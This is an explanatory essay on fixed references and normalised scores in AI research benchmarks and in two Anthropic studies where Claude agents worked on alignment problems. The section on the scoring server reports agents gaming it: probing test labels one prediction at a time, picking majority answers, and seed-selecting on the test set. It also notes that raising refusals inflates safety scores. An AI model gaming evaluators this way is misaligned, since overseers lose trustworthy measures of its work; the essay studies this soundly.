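Progress on Anthropic's training-code task was just as quick. Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

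If Anthropic had given a reward for matching the human result of a 4x speedup, models would have gone from earning it fairly rarely to earning it nearly always in under a year. But the speedup over the fixed starting code still separates a model that reaches 20x from one that reaches 52x. A reference can therefore be out of date as a threshold and still work as the zero point of a scale. Anthropic cautions against reading much into the absolute speedup, since it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code had, and recommends comparing models with each other and with the human result. These are the company's own results on a private task, so outsiders can't check them.

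Agents beat the references in the RSI-Forge environments almost at once. At least one model won in 68 of the 120 environments, and Wang and colleagues credit GPT-5.6-sol with wins in 65 of them, Claude Opus 5 in 63, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 54 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 24. The first three models must therefore all have beaten the reference in the same 46 or more environments (65 + 63 + 54 − 2 × 68).

Age can't explain this, because the references came from 2026 papers. They were weak for these agents from the start. An agent that wins one of three sessions may not win nearly every time, so 68 is an upper limit on the number of stale references for these four models, and the true number may be much lower.

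Haiku had 24 wins and GPT-5.6-sol had 65, which also shows that whether a reference is out of date depends on the agent. A reference that is no longer useful for training GPT-5.6-sol may still suit Haiku, so the designer can keep it for training weaker models.

### Signs of a stale reference

A stale reference leaves three traces in the log: a pass rate near 1, attempts that all earn the same reward, and scores far above the reference. Each can have another cause:

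| Sign | Other possible cause | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly every attempt passes | Agents have found a way to cheat | Read a sample of the passing attempts |
| Attempts earn identical rewards | A cap hides real differences | Look at the scores before capping |
| Scores far above the reference | A timing fault or a data leak | Regrade the best submission on a clean machine |

In an analysis of eight attempts per task, Cole and colleagues picked the best attempt by its raw development score, because capping the normalised score can create false ties. They add that some tasks also cap the score inside their own formula, so attempts that differ may still get the same "raw" score. The log should therefore record the accuracy or running time itself.

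When scores are far above the reference, comparing the best attempt with the median one helps explain why. If a single attempt is at 5 and the median is at 0.9, a fault is likely. If the median itself is at 2, the reference is probably weak or old.

A designer who watches only the average over a benchmark may notice too late that a reference is out of date. Anthropic points out that benchmarks often saturate below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or unsolvable. If a tenth of the tasks in an environment set are broken, the average pass rate will level off at about 90%, even if every working task has become trivial.

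The following rule applies to a single task in training. It uses the last 64 valid attempts, which is eight groups of eight, so it needs no extra runs:

1. Flag the task if at least 58 of the 64 attempts beat the reference.
2. Read some of the winning attempts and regrade the best ones. If they cheated, repair the grader and leave the reference alone.
3. Compare the spread of the raw scores with the spread from rerunning one submission with new seeds.
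4. If the raw scores spread much more widely than the reruns, the task still separates good attempts from poor ones. Keep the task and raise the reference.
5. If the two spreads are about equal, nothing is left to reward. Make the task harder or retire it.

A cutoff of 58 makes false alarms rare. If the agent's true pass rate is 80%, at which a threshold reward still works well, the rule flags the task only about 2% of the time. If the true rate is 95%, the rule flags it 96% of the time. Steps 3 to 5 need a noise estimate. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.012 for the 64 accuracies and 0.004 for the reruns. The real differences between attempts then have a standard deviation of about √(0.012² − 0.004²) ≈ 0.011, so there is plenty left to learn. If the 64 accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.005, the real part would be 0.003, which is smaller than the noise.

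An evaluation provides much less data. MLE-bench recommends at least three runs per competition, and an agent with a 70% chance of a medal on each run has about a one-in-three chance of winning three out of three. Three medals in three runs therefore don't show that a medal threshold is out of date, but they are a reason to run the competition a few more times.

### Four remedies and their price

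| Remedy | When it fits | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new reference for the same task | The reference is weak but the task has room | Tuning and measuring it; old rewards need conversion |
| A harder task | Agents are close to the best possible score, or the solution is public | Building and checking a new environment; no way to convert old results |
| A new version of the whole scale | Many tasks change at once | Running old agents on both versions |
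| Retirement | The task no longer separates agents | A shorter list of tasks and the end of a series |

A new reference usually takes fewer tokens than a new environment. In RSI-Forge, the reference took about 3% of an environment's tokens, so a designer could make about 30 new reproductions with the tokens needed for one new environment. Reusing the agents' own winning solutions takes even fewer, since they already exist. The designer should treat them only as candidates until a run with fresh seeds and an independent rebuild confirm the gain.

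A new reference can't help if the old one is already close to the best possible score. Wang and colleagues check for this during task construction. If the reproduced method comes too close to the target, the author agent must revise the target or the task conditions. Reaching the target doesn't prove that a task has no room left for improvement, though, because the target is only a normalisation point, and some RSI-Forge solvers scored above it.

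When the reference is a human leaderboard, the designer can't ask the original teams to try again with modern tools. The designer could raise the pass mark from bronze to gold, but that would give no signal on many of the competitions where agents still fail. Chan and colleagues recommend new competitions to guard against memorised solutions, and these would also provide newer human results.

Good references for harder tasks are scarce, and the longer the tasks are, the more their references depend on estimates. Kwa and colleagues timed people on more than 800 attempts, for a total of 2,529 hours, to calibrate METR's original suite. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, it raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had human times for only five of them. It relies on estimates for the others, and METR's analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates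 fall within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at ten hours could easily take three hours or thirty.

Retiring a task takes the least work and is reasonable when every current agent solves it. The designer can still run the task occasionally, since a new agent that fails it probably has a bug. But if the designer retires every task that agents solve, the average score will fall even though no agent has got worse.

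### The arithmetic of a new reference

Suppose the starting solution has an accuracy of 0.50 and the reference 0.60, and the designer later finds a better reference at 0.70. The reward is (*s* − 0.50) divided by the gap between starting solution and reference, which was 0.10 and is now 0.20:

| Accuracy | Reward with the old reference | Reward with the new reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
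| 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.62 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.66 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.70 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

An agent with an accuracy of 0.66 earned a reward of 1.6 last month and earns 0.8 today. If the designer puts old and new rewards in one table, an old agent with an accuracy of 0.62 and a reward of 1.2 appears to beat a new agent with an accuracy of 0.66 and a reward of 0.8. The training curve would also drop by half when the reference changes, which could look like a collapse in the agent's ability.

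The harm from replacing a reference during training depends on which attempts the training method compares. GRPO compares attempts within a group, so replacing the reference between groups does no harm as long as every attempt in a group is scored against the same reference. A method that learns from stored attempts would favour those scored before the change, because they have higher rewards.

If the starting solution and the test data are unchanged, the designer can convert an old reward by multiplying it by 0.10/0.20, so 1.6 becomes 0.8. This fails if the old reward was capped. With a cap at 1, the accuracy of 0.66 would have been stored as a reward of 1, which converts to 0.5 instead of 0.8. The designer can't recover the correct value from the capped reward, because every accuracy from 0.60 upwards produced the same number. Storing the raw score with every reward, along with a label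 for the reference used, avoids this problem.

### A worked case: METR's two suites

When the tasks themselves change, the old results can't be converted by multiplication. METR faced this problem when it updated its time-horizon suite, which covers software tasks in general, including RE-Bench. METR doesn't use the suite as a training reward, but a designer of research environments would face the same problem. For version 1.1, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The total rose from 170 to 228.

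METR then estimated the horizons again for 14 of the 33 models it had measured with version 1.0. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed large changes to the software that connects them to their tools, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. These are the horizons of four of the 14, in minutes:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
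| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Both columns cover the same models. GPT-5's horizon is 16 times GPT-4's in version 1.0 and 59 times in version 1.1. Comparing GPT-4's old figure with GPT-5's new one would give a ratio of 25, which is wrong on either scale. The confidence intervals are so wide that most of the new estimates fall inside the old intervals, and METR attributes the changes partly to random noise.

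Even so, the update affected a widely quoted conclusion. The horizon's doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over the full period since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, but only because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it did not remeasure.

METR had also moved to different evaluation software, so to separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new, and o3 had 94 and 78. METR concludes that the software explains a relatively small share of the changes.

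All this work helped only briefly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated and calls for even longer tasks.

A similar exercise for MLE-bench would take far more compute. One run through the 75 competitions takes 1,800 GPU-hours at the standard 24 hours each, so three runs of all 26 agents on the leaderboard would take about 140,000. The maintainers also couldn't run 12 of those agents, because the agents' code isn't public. A designer who expects to change the tasks should therefore archive each agent's code from the start, or at least keep a few standard agents that can run on every version.

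### Planned versions or continuous updating

The designer can make such changes one by one or collect them for a planned new version. Chan and colleagues have postponed fixing MLE-bench's known faults to keep the existing leaderboard valid. They plan to release the fixes together in a second version, with a column that tells the two sets of results apart. Until then, new entries have to include the faulty competitions, such as the pizza competition, whose answers leaked. The delay does limited harm in an evaluation, where readers can look up the known issues, but a similar delay in training would keep rewarding an agent for finding the leak.

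Continuous updating repairs faults sooner and keeps the reference challenging, but it gives up much of what freezing was meant to provide. Suppose the grader gives a reward of 1 for beating the current reference and then replaces the reference with the winning result. An agent that can go from 0.60 to 0.70 gets 1 if it does so in one step and 4 if it does so in four steps of 0.025. Only an agent that carries notes from one attempt to the next could plan this, and there is no evidence here that any has done so. But research agents increasingly keep notes, and a designer can avoid the problem by not letting the agent's own results move the reference during a run.

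A change usually needs a new version only if the designer can't apply it to every old result. METR found a mistake in the formula that turns pass rates into time horizons, and on 3 March 2026 it corrected the formula in place. The horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and those of earlier models changed less. Since METR had stored every run, it could recalculate every model's horizon, and the corrected figures remain comparable with each other. They aren't comparable with figures copied before the correction, so its date has to appear next to the numbers.

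By this test, MLE-bench's maintainers could drop the pizza competition immediately. All 26 entries have grading reports with a result for each competition, so anyone could recompute the medal rates over the remaining 74. But replacing a faulty test set requires new predictions from every agent, so it belongs in a new version. Moving to new GPUs makes stored running times wrong and requires timing the same reference code again.

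For training, it is probably most practical to keep one version of the references fixed for the whole run, switch off any task that the rule above flags, and introduce new references when the next run starts. The exception is a fault that lets agents cheat, which the designer should fix at once, even if this causes a break in the curve. The designer should measure progress on a separate set of tasks whose scale doesn't change when the training references do. When a new version starts, the designer can score a few saved agents on both versions, as METR did, and keep both series of scores public. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, still provides the data and analysis code for version 1.0.

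The series above suggest reviewing the references with each new generation of models instead of once a year. MLE-bench's best medal rate roughly doubled in the eight months to January 2026. RE-Bench's pass mark was a real test for Claude Opus 4.5, but its successor was nearly certain to reach it.

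## Fixed references in alignment research

The tasks so far have been ordinary engineering problems, such as forecasting demand or speeding up a program. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and much of it has no score to compare with a reference. Two 2026 studies from Anthropic's fellows programme used alignment problems that do have a score and measured AI agents on a fixed scale. Both studies are evaluations, in which the scores guided the agents' search but did not train the underlying models.

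### Performance gap recovered

The April study is about weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the work being supervised, and nobody can run that experiment yet. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a substitute in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor:

1. Train a small model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the weak performance. Then have it label new examples, which it does with mistakes.
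2. Train a large model on those flawed labels. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy, the strong ceiling, estimates what the large model could do with a perfect supervisor.

The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

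Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a normalised score with the weak teacher at 0 and the strong ceiling at 1. If the teacher's accuracy is 0.60 and the ceiling is 0.80, a large model that learns from the teacher and reaches 0.70 has a PGR of 0.5. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% with an extra training term that rewards confident predictions.

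The ceiling is a trained model, so the designer can undertune it like any other reference. In the example, an accuracy of 0.794 gives a PGR of 0.97. If the designer had trained the ceiling carelessly and measured its accuracy as 0.78, the same 0.794 would give a PGR of 1.08.

The ceiling also depends on the data used to train it. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), the best weakly supervised method beat the ceiling by an average of 0.11 points in its training domain. In other domains, it fell 5.45 points short of a ceiling trained on correct labels from those domains. The weak labels accounted for 0.23 of those points, and training on a different domain accounted for the other 5.22. A designer who tests on unfamiliar data therefore has to state whether a score of 1 means the ceiling trained on the original domain or the one trained on the test domain.

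### Two researchers and nine agents

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The task was to decide which of two chat responses is better. The agents worked in separate sandboxes and shared findings and code. They had no correct labels, but they could send predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR.

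For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, drawing labels from the student's own knowledge, and training the student to write critiques that help the teacher. The best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing and model use.

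The 0.23 had no effect on the agents' scores, because both ends of the PGR scale are models. A lax human reference could not make the score cheap to earn here, but it does affect how impressive 0.97 looks, and there are several reasons to think the humans' methods had less tuning than the agents':

- At eight hours a day, two people working for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. They also divided that time among four methods.
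- The agents began with the researchers' finished code for those methods.
- The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones.
- People chose the nine starting directions, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these directions reached almost three times the human PGR, which is somewhat under 0.7.

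One of the agents' simpler methods reached 0.68, which suggests that the researchers had left a lot untried. It trains the student on the half of the data where the teacher is most confident, then continues on all the data at half the learning rate. Training on confident labels was already one of the four known methods, so the agents' main addition was the second phase.

More tuning of the four methods would probably not have reached 0.97, since most of the baselines stayed near 0.2 on all three of Wen and colleagues' tasks. The agents almost certainly found better methods. But the conclusion that they "outperform human researchers" is based on comparing a week of tuning known methods with a much longer open-ended search. A fairer reference would come from researchers who could also invent methods and had the same scoring server and as many hours.

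The ceiling may also have had less tuning. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, combines the predictions of 16 training runs. If the ceiling is a single run, some of that score comes from averaging, and averaging several runs would have raised the ceiling as well.

### What the scoring server gave away

The agents could not change the teacher's score or the ceiling, and none of the hacks that Wen and colleagues report involved changing either. They raised the agents' own scores instead:

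- On a task of checking answers to maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, without using the teacher.
- On a task of checking code, agents worked out which model had written each solution and which models were usually correct. They also ran the code against tests of their own, which gave them the answers directly.
- Agents tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best test score and used it to train the next generation of models.
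- Agents extracted test labels by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the PGR rose.

Suppose the test set has 1,000 examples and the gap between teacher and ceiling is 0.20. Correcting one prediction raises the accuracy by 0.001 and the PGR by 0.005, so an agent can learn the label with a single query. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. If they had been wrong on half of them, the PGR would rise by little more than 0.01, but with 1,000 queries they could learn every label in the test set.

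Wen and colleagues allowed unlimited submissions and acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their queries and the same hacks appeared. Burns and colleagues had a milder form of the problem, since they also measured against correct labels many times while developing their methods. They held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks for a final test.

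The researchers had not predicted any of these hacks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them. Test data from different conditions can expose many gains that don't generalise, but they did not help on the maths and code tasks because the shortcuts worked on those data too. For example, if the most common answer is usually right for both easy and hard problems, testing on hard problems won't expose a method that simply picks that answer. Wen and colleagues had chosen the chat task for the main search because it was the hardest to hack.

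### Other tasks and a production model

Trying the methods on tasks that the search never touched is a better test of the 0.97. Anthropic applied two of the best methods to the maths and code tasks, tuning their settings but leaving the methods unchanged. The top method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about double the best human-tuned result on code. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's untrained answers, which were much weaker for code.

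The maths result is strong evidence that the top method did not just overfit the chat test set, but the drop to 0.47 shows that a method's PGR on one task is a poor predictor of its PGR on another.

Anthropic also tried a method in its production training system, where Claude Sonnet 4 had to learn which chat replies are more helpful. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. According to Wen and colleagues, this method had a PGR of 0.78 and worked by estimating how likely each weak label is to be correct and adjusting the labels accordingly. Anthropic's summary instead calls it the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method had failed. If Wen and colleagues are right, nobody has tested the method with a PGR of 0.97 at that scale.

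They blame the weak signal from the production model, which had only faint preferences when asked to pick reply A or B. They tested only one method with one way of asking, which is too little to show that the agents' methods fail on large models, but the result gives no sign that those methods work there either.

### Safety headroom closed

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covers ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training). Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator.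 Another model read the code beforehand and rejected any method that used benchmark data or learned from a stronger model.

Three to five public benchmarks measure each failure. On each one, the score is the share of the safety headroom that the method closed:

headroom closed = (score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

If the untrained model gives safe answers 60% of the time and the trained one 90%, the method has closed 75% of the headroom. The top of the scale is a perfect score rather than a trained model's score. A perfect score needs no tuning and never goes out of date, but it may be unreachable, for example because some benchmark labels are wrong. A method that closes 26% of the headroom could therefore be poor or close to the best possible.

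The agents' overall score is the geometric mean over the benchmarks. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 34%, while one that closes 50% on all three scores 50%. An ordinary average would rank the first method higher. A method that leaves any benchmark at or below its starting level scores zero.

Single benchmarks turned out to be poor references. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents work on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes, and scored the team on only one benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others for the same failure. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark had similar results, with almost no average change on the benchmarks they hadn't seen.

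A frozen reference also serves as a floor. The evaluator disqualifies a method if the trained model scores lower than the untrained one on any of three tests (general knowledge, school maths and following instructions) and the two 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The instruction test has only 200 prompts, and at an accuracy of 0.70 each interval extends about 6 points either way, so a drop of up to about 13 points doesn't disqualify a method. The instruction score fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. Each drop is within the margin of error, but a fall in all ten is hard to explain by chance, even though some of the methods share a target model and therefore a starting score.

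If a designer used this score as a training reward, agents could learn to use up that allowance. Comparing the two models' answers prompt by prompt would detect smaller drops without adding prompts.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year of work in technical AI safety, each of whom had published on at least one of the ten failures. The ideas covered seven failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method. The study team then implemented the methods faithfully and trained each one with three seeds. The table uses figures from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of the paper. The human column counts only ideas that passed the three-test floor:

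| Failure | Human ideas | Best human idea | Best agent method | Hours until the agents led |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deception | 6 | 51% | 82% | 9.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 67% | 14.5 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 26% | 7.4 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 2% | 79% | 2.8 |
| Power seeking | 1 | 0% | 41% | 3.5 |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 60% | 6.7 |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 96% | 0.0 |

Three of the human ideas closed more headroom than the table shows but did not meet the floor. They closed 68% of the headroom for deception, 15% for prompt injection and 23% for power seeking.

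Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison, mainly because the researchers could not revise their ideas. The agents saw a score after every attempt, but the researchers never saw one. This matters a lot because one stuck benchmark reduces the total to zero. An agent that gets a zero can see which benchmark caused it and fix that in the next attempt, but a researcher cannot.

The agents' figure is also inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The size of the benchmarks, about 200 examples each on average, allows a rough estimate of the inflation. If the untrained model scores about 0.5, the random error of a later score is about 3.5 points of accuracy, or 7 points of headroom. The error of the mean over three benchmarks is then about 4 points, so the best of 150 equally good methods would look about 11 points better than it is. The real inflation is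 probably smaller, because the methods were not equally good and were all tested on the same examples. It could still explain much of the 14-point lead on sycophancy, but not the leads of 31 points or more on the other failures.

For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were nearly the same. Both train the model to answer under pressure as it does when asked plainly, using its own honest answers as the target. Chen and colleagues say the two differ mainly in their refinements, so the performance gap between them probably reflects 48 hours of feedback more than a better idea.

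In another comparison, 30 teams of agents that each started from one of the human ideas scored similarly to 30 teams that chose their own direction. This doesn't settle how good the human ideas would have been with more tuning, because the agents could abandon them. In a related test on jailbreaks, teams with different starting ideas had mostly settled on the same family of methods by the second half of the run.

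Neither study therefore has the human reference that would answer the question, because in neither could the researchers both invent methods and iterate on them. In April they could iterate but kept to known methods, and in August they could not iterate. A suitable reference would be affordable at the scale of these studies. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, eight hours of work on one idea costs $1,200, and a researcher working for a week with feedback would cost about $6,000. Five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960 in model use, not counting the GPUs.

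### Larger models and open-ended audits

Chen and colleagues tested whether the methods transfer to larger models. For each failure, they picked the leading method with the best score on a hidden benchmark and applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had worked with. For deception, they moved from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. Each chosen method also beat the untrained larger model on the hidden benchmark. These models are still small, but the results are better evidence of transfer than the single attempt with Claude Sonnet 4.

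They also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios meant to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model rates the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every type of failure.

Petri also gives a check on the scale itself. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from the bottom, middle and top of the agents' leaderboard:

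| Failure | Untrained | Lowest-ranked method | 10th percentile | Middle | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement comes in the lower half of the leaderboard. For deception, the top method is no safer than the middle one, and the lowest-ranked method is worse than no training despite its positive score. Chen and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the small models can't get much safer, and they don't claim a general pattern from four methods on two failures. If the pattern is general, a training reward based on headroom would give the most reward for gains that an independent audit can't detect, and capping it near the middle of the leaderboard would lose little.

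In separate runs, 12 agents spent a week on a model with 32 billion parameters and another 12 on one with 72 billion. Petri scored ten safety problems at once. The highest score on the smaller model was 48.0, but the evaluator rejected it because the trained model refused too many harmless requests. The best accepted score was 21.6, and every submission that scored between the two failed the same check. Refusing more is the easiest way to look safe, so without this check, which is a second frozen floor, the agents would have scored highest by making the model less useful.

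A further experiment used an unusually demanding reference, Anthropic's released Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on training data for an early version of that model and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full training. But Claude Sonnet 5 optimised for the Petri audit used for the comparison, while the released model's training also had to serve other aims, so the two results are less close than they look.

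### Which alignment questions can have a frozen reference

Both studies depend on known correct answers. Headroom closed requires trusted benchmarks, and PGR requires correct labels for all three of its accuracies, including the teacher's. Burns and colleagues note that such labels won't exist for tasks that only superhuman models can solve. Nobody could therefore calculate a PGR in the situation that weak-to-strong supervision is meant to represent.

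An average can also hide the most dangerous errors. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) argues that overall accuracy doesn't reveal cases where the strong model is confidently wrong and the weak one is uncertain. A student with a PGR of 0.97 could have most of its remaining errors in such cases, which its supervisor is least able to catch.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that questions in alignment research normally lack known answers. Researchers want to know whether a model will do something harmful once people rely on it, but they can't safely deploy it to find out. Instead, they measure substitutes, such as results from honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results imply. The paper's term for such judgements is "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks",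 which are tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A reward based on human approval would teach agents to make the mistakes that people miss.

Chen and colleagues accept much of this. They chose failures that already have public benchmarks and note that new or rare failures have none, so agents have nothing to optimise. Some failures may also appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each measurement slow and expensive. Anthropic likewise says it picked a problem unusually well suited to automation.

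The reply is that researchers can carve out parts of the larger question that do have answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest several, though not as rewards with references. The third column below lists references that a designer could measure in advance:

| Subtask | Source of the answer | Possible frozen reference | What stays unmeasured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reduce a known failure | Several public benchmarks | A known method, tuned with feedback | Failures without a benchmark |
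| Predict the results of honesty tests | Running the tests | Researchers' forecasts | Whether the tests measure honesty |
| Continue a research project that ended after the model's training data | The project's results | The original team's progress | Whether the results hold for stronger models |
| Find errors planted in a set of papers | A record of the planted errors | The share that human reviewers find | Errors that nobody thought to plant |
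| Answer questions that experts find easy and others find hard | The experts | Non-experts without help | Questions that no expert can answer |

These are real research tasks, and an agent that did them well would save people a lot of work. But doing a subtask well may not answer the question that motivated it. An agent that perfectly predicts the results of honesty tests has learned what the tests measure, and if the tests are flawed, so is the reward. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could be used to train agents to judge vaguer work. That depends on the methods transferring to tasks where nobody can check them, and the top method's PGR fell by half between two tasks where people could check them.

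Splitting a question into smaller ones still leaves some judgements to make. One example from Bowkis and colleagues is how far results from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model apply to the next large one. Experts may disagree about this, which would leave no agreed answer to freeze. Bowkis and colleagues nevertheless expect splitting to help wherever the smaller judgements are easier than the original.

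Combining the evidence may be the hardest part of alignment research to score against a fixed reference. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong may be close to 10%. One agent might report the first figure and another the second. A designer could test how well agents combine evidence on past events whose outcomes are known, as Bowkis and colleagues propose, and use the accuracy of human forecasters as the reference. But for the new model, there is no record of outcomes to score either agent against before people have to decide whether to deploy it.
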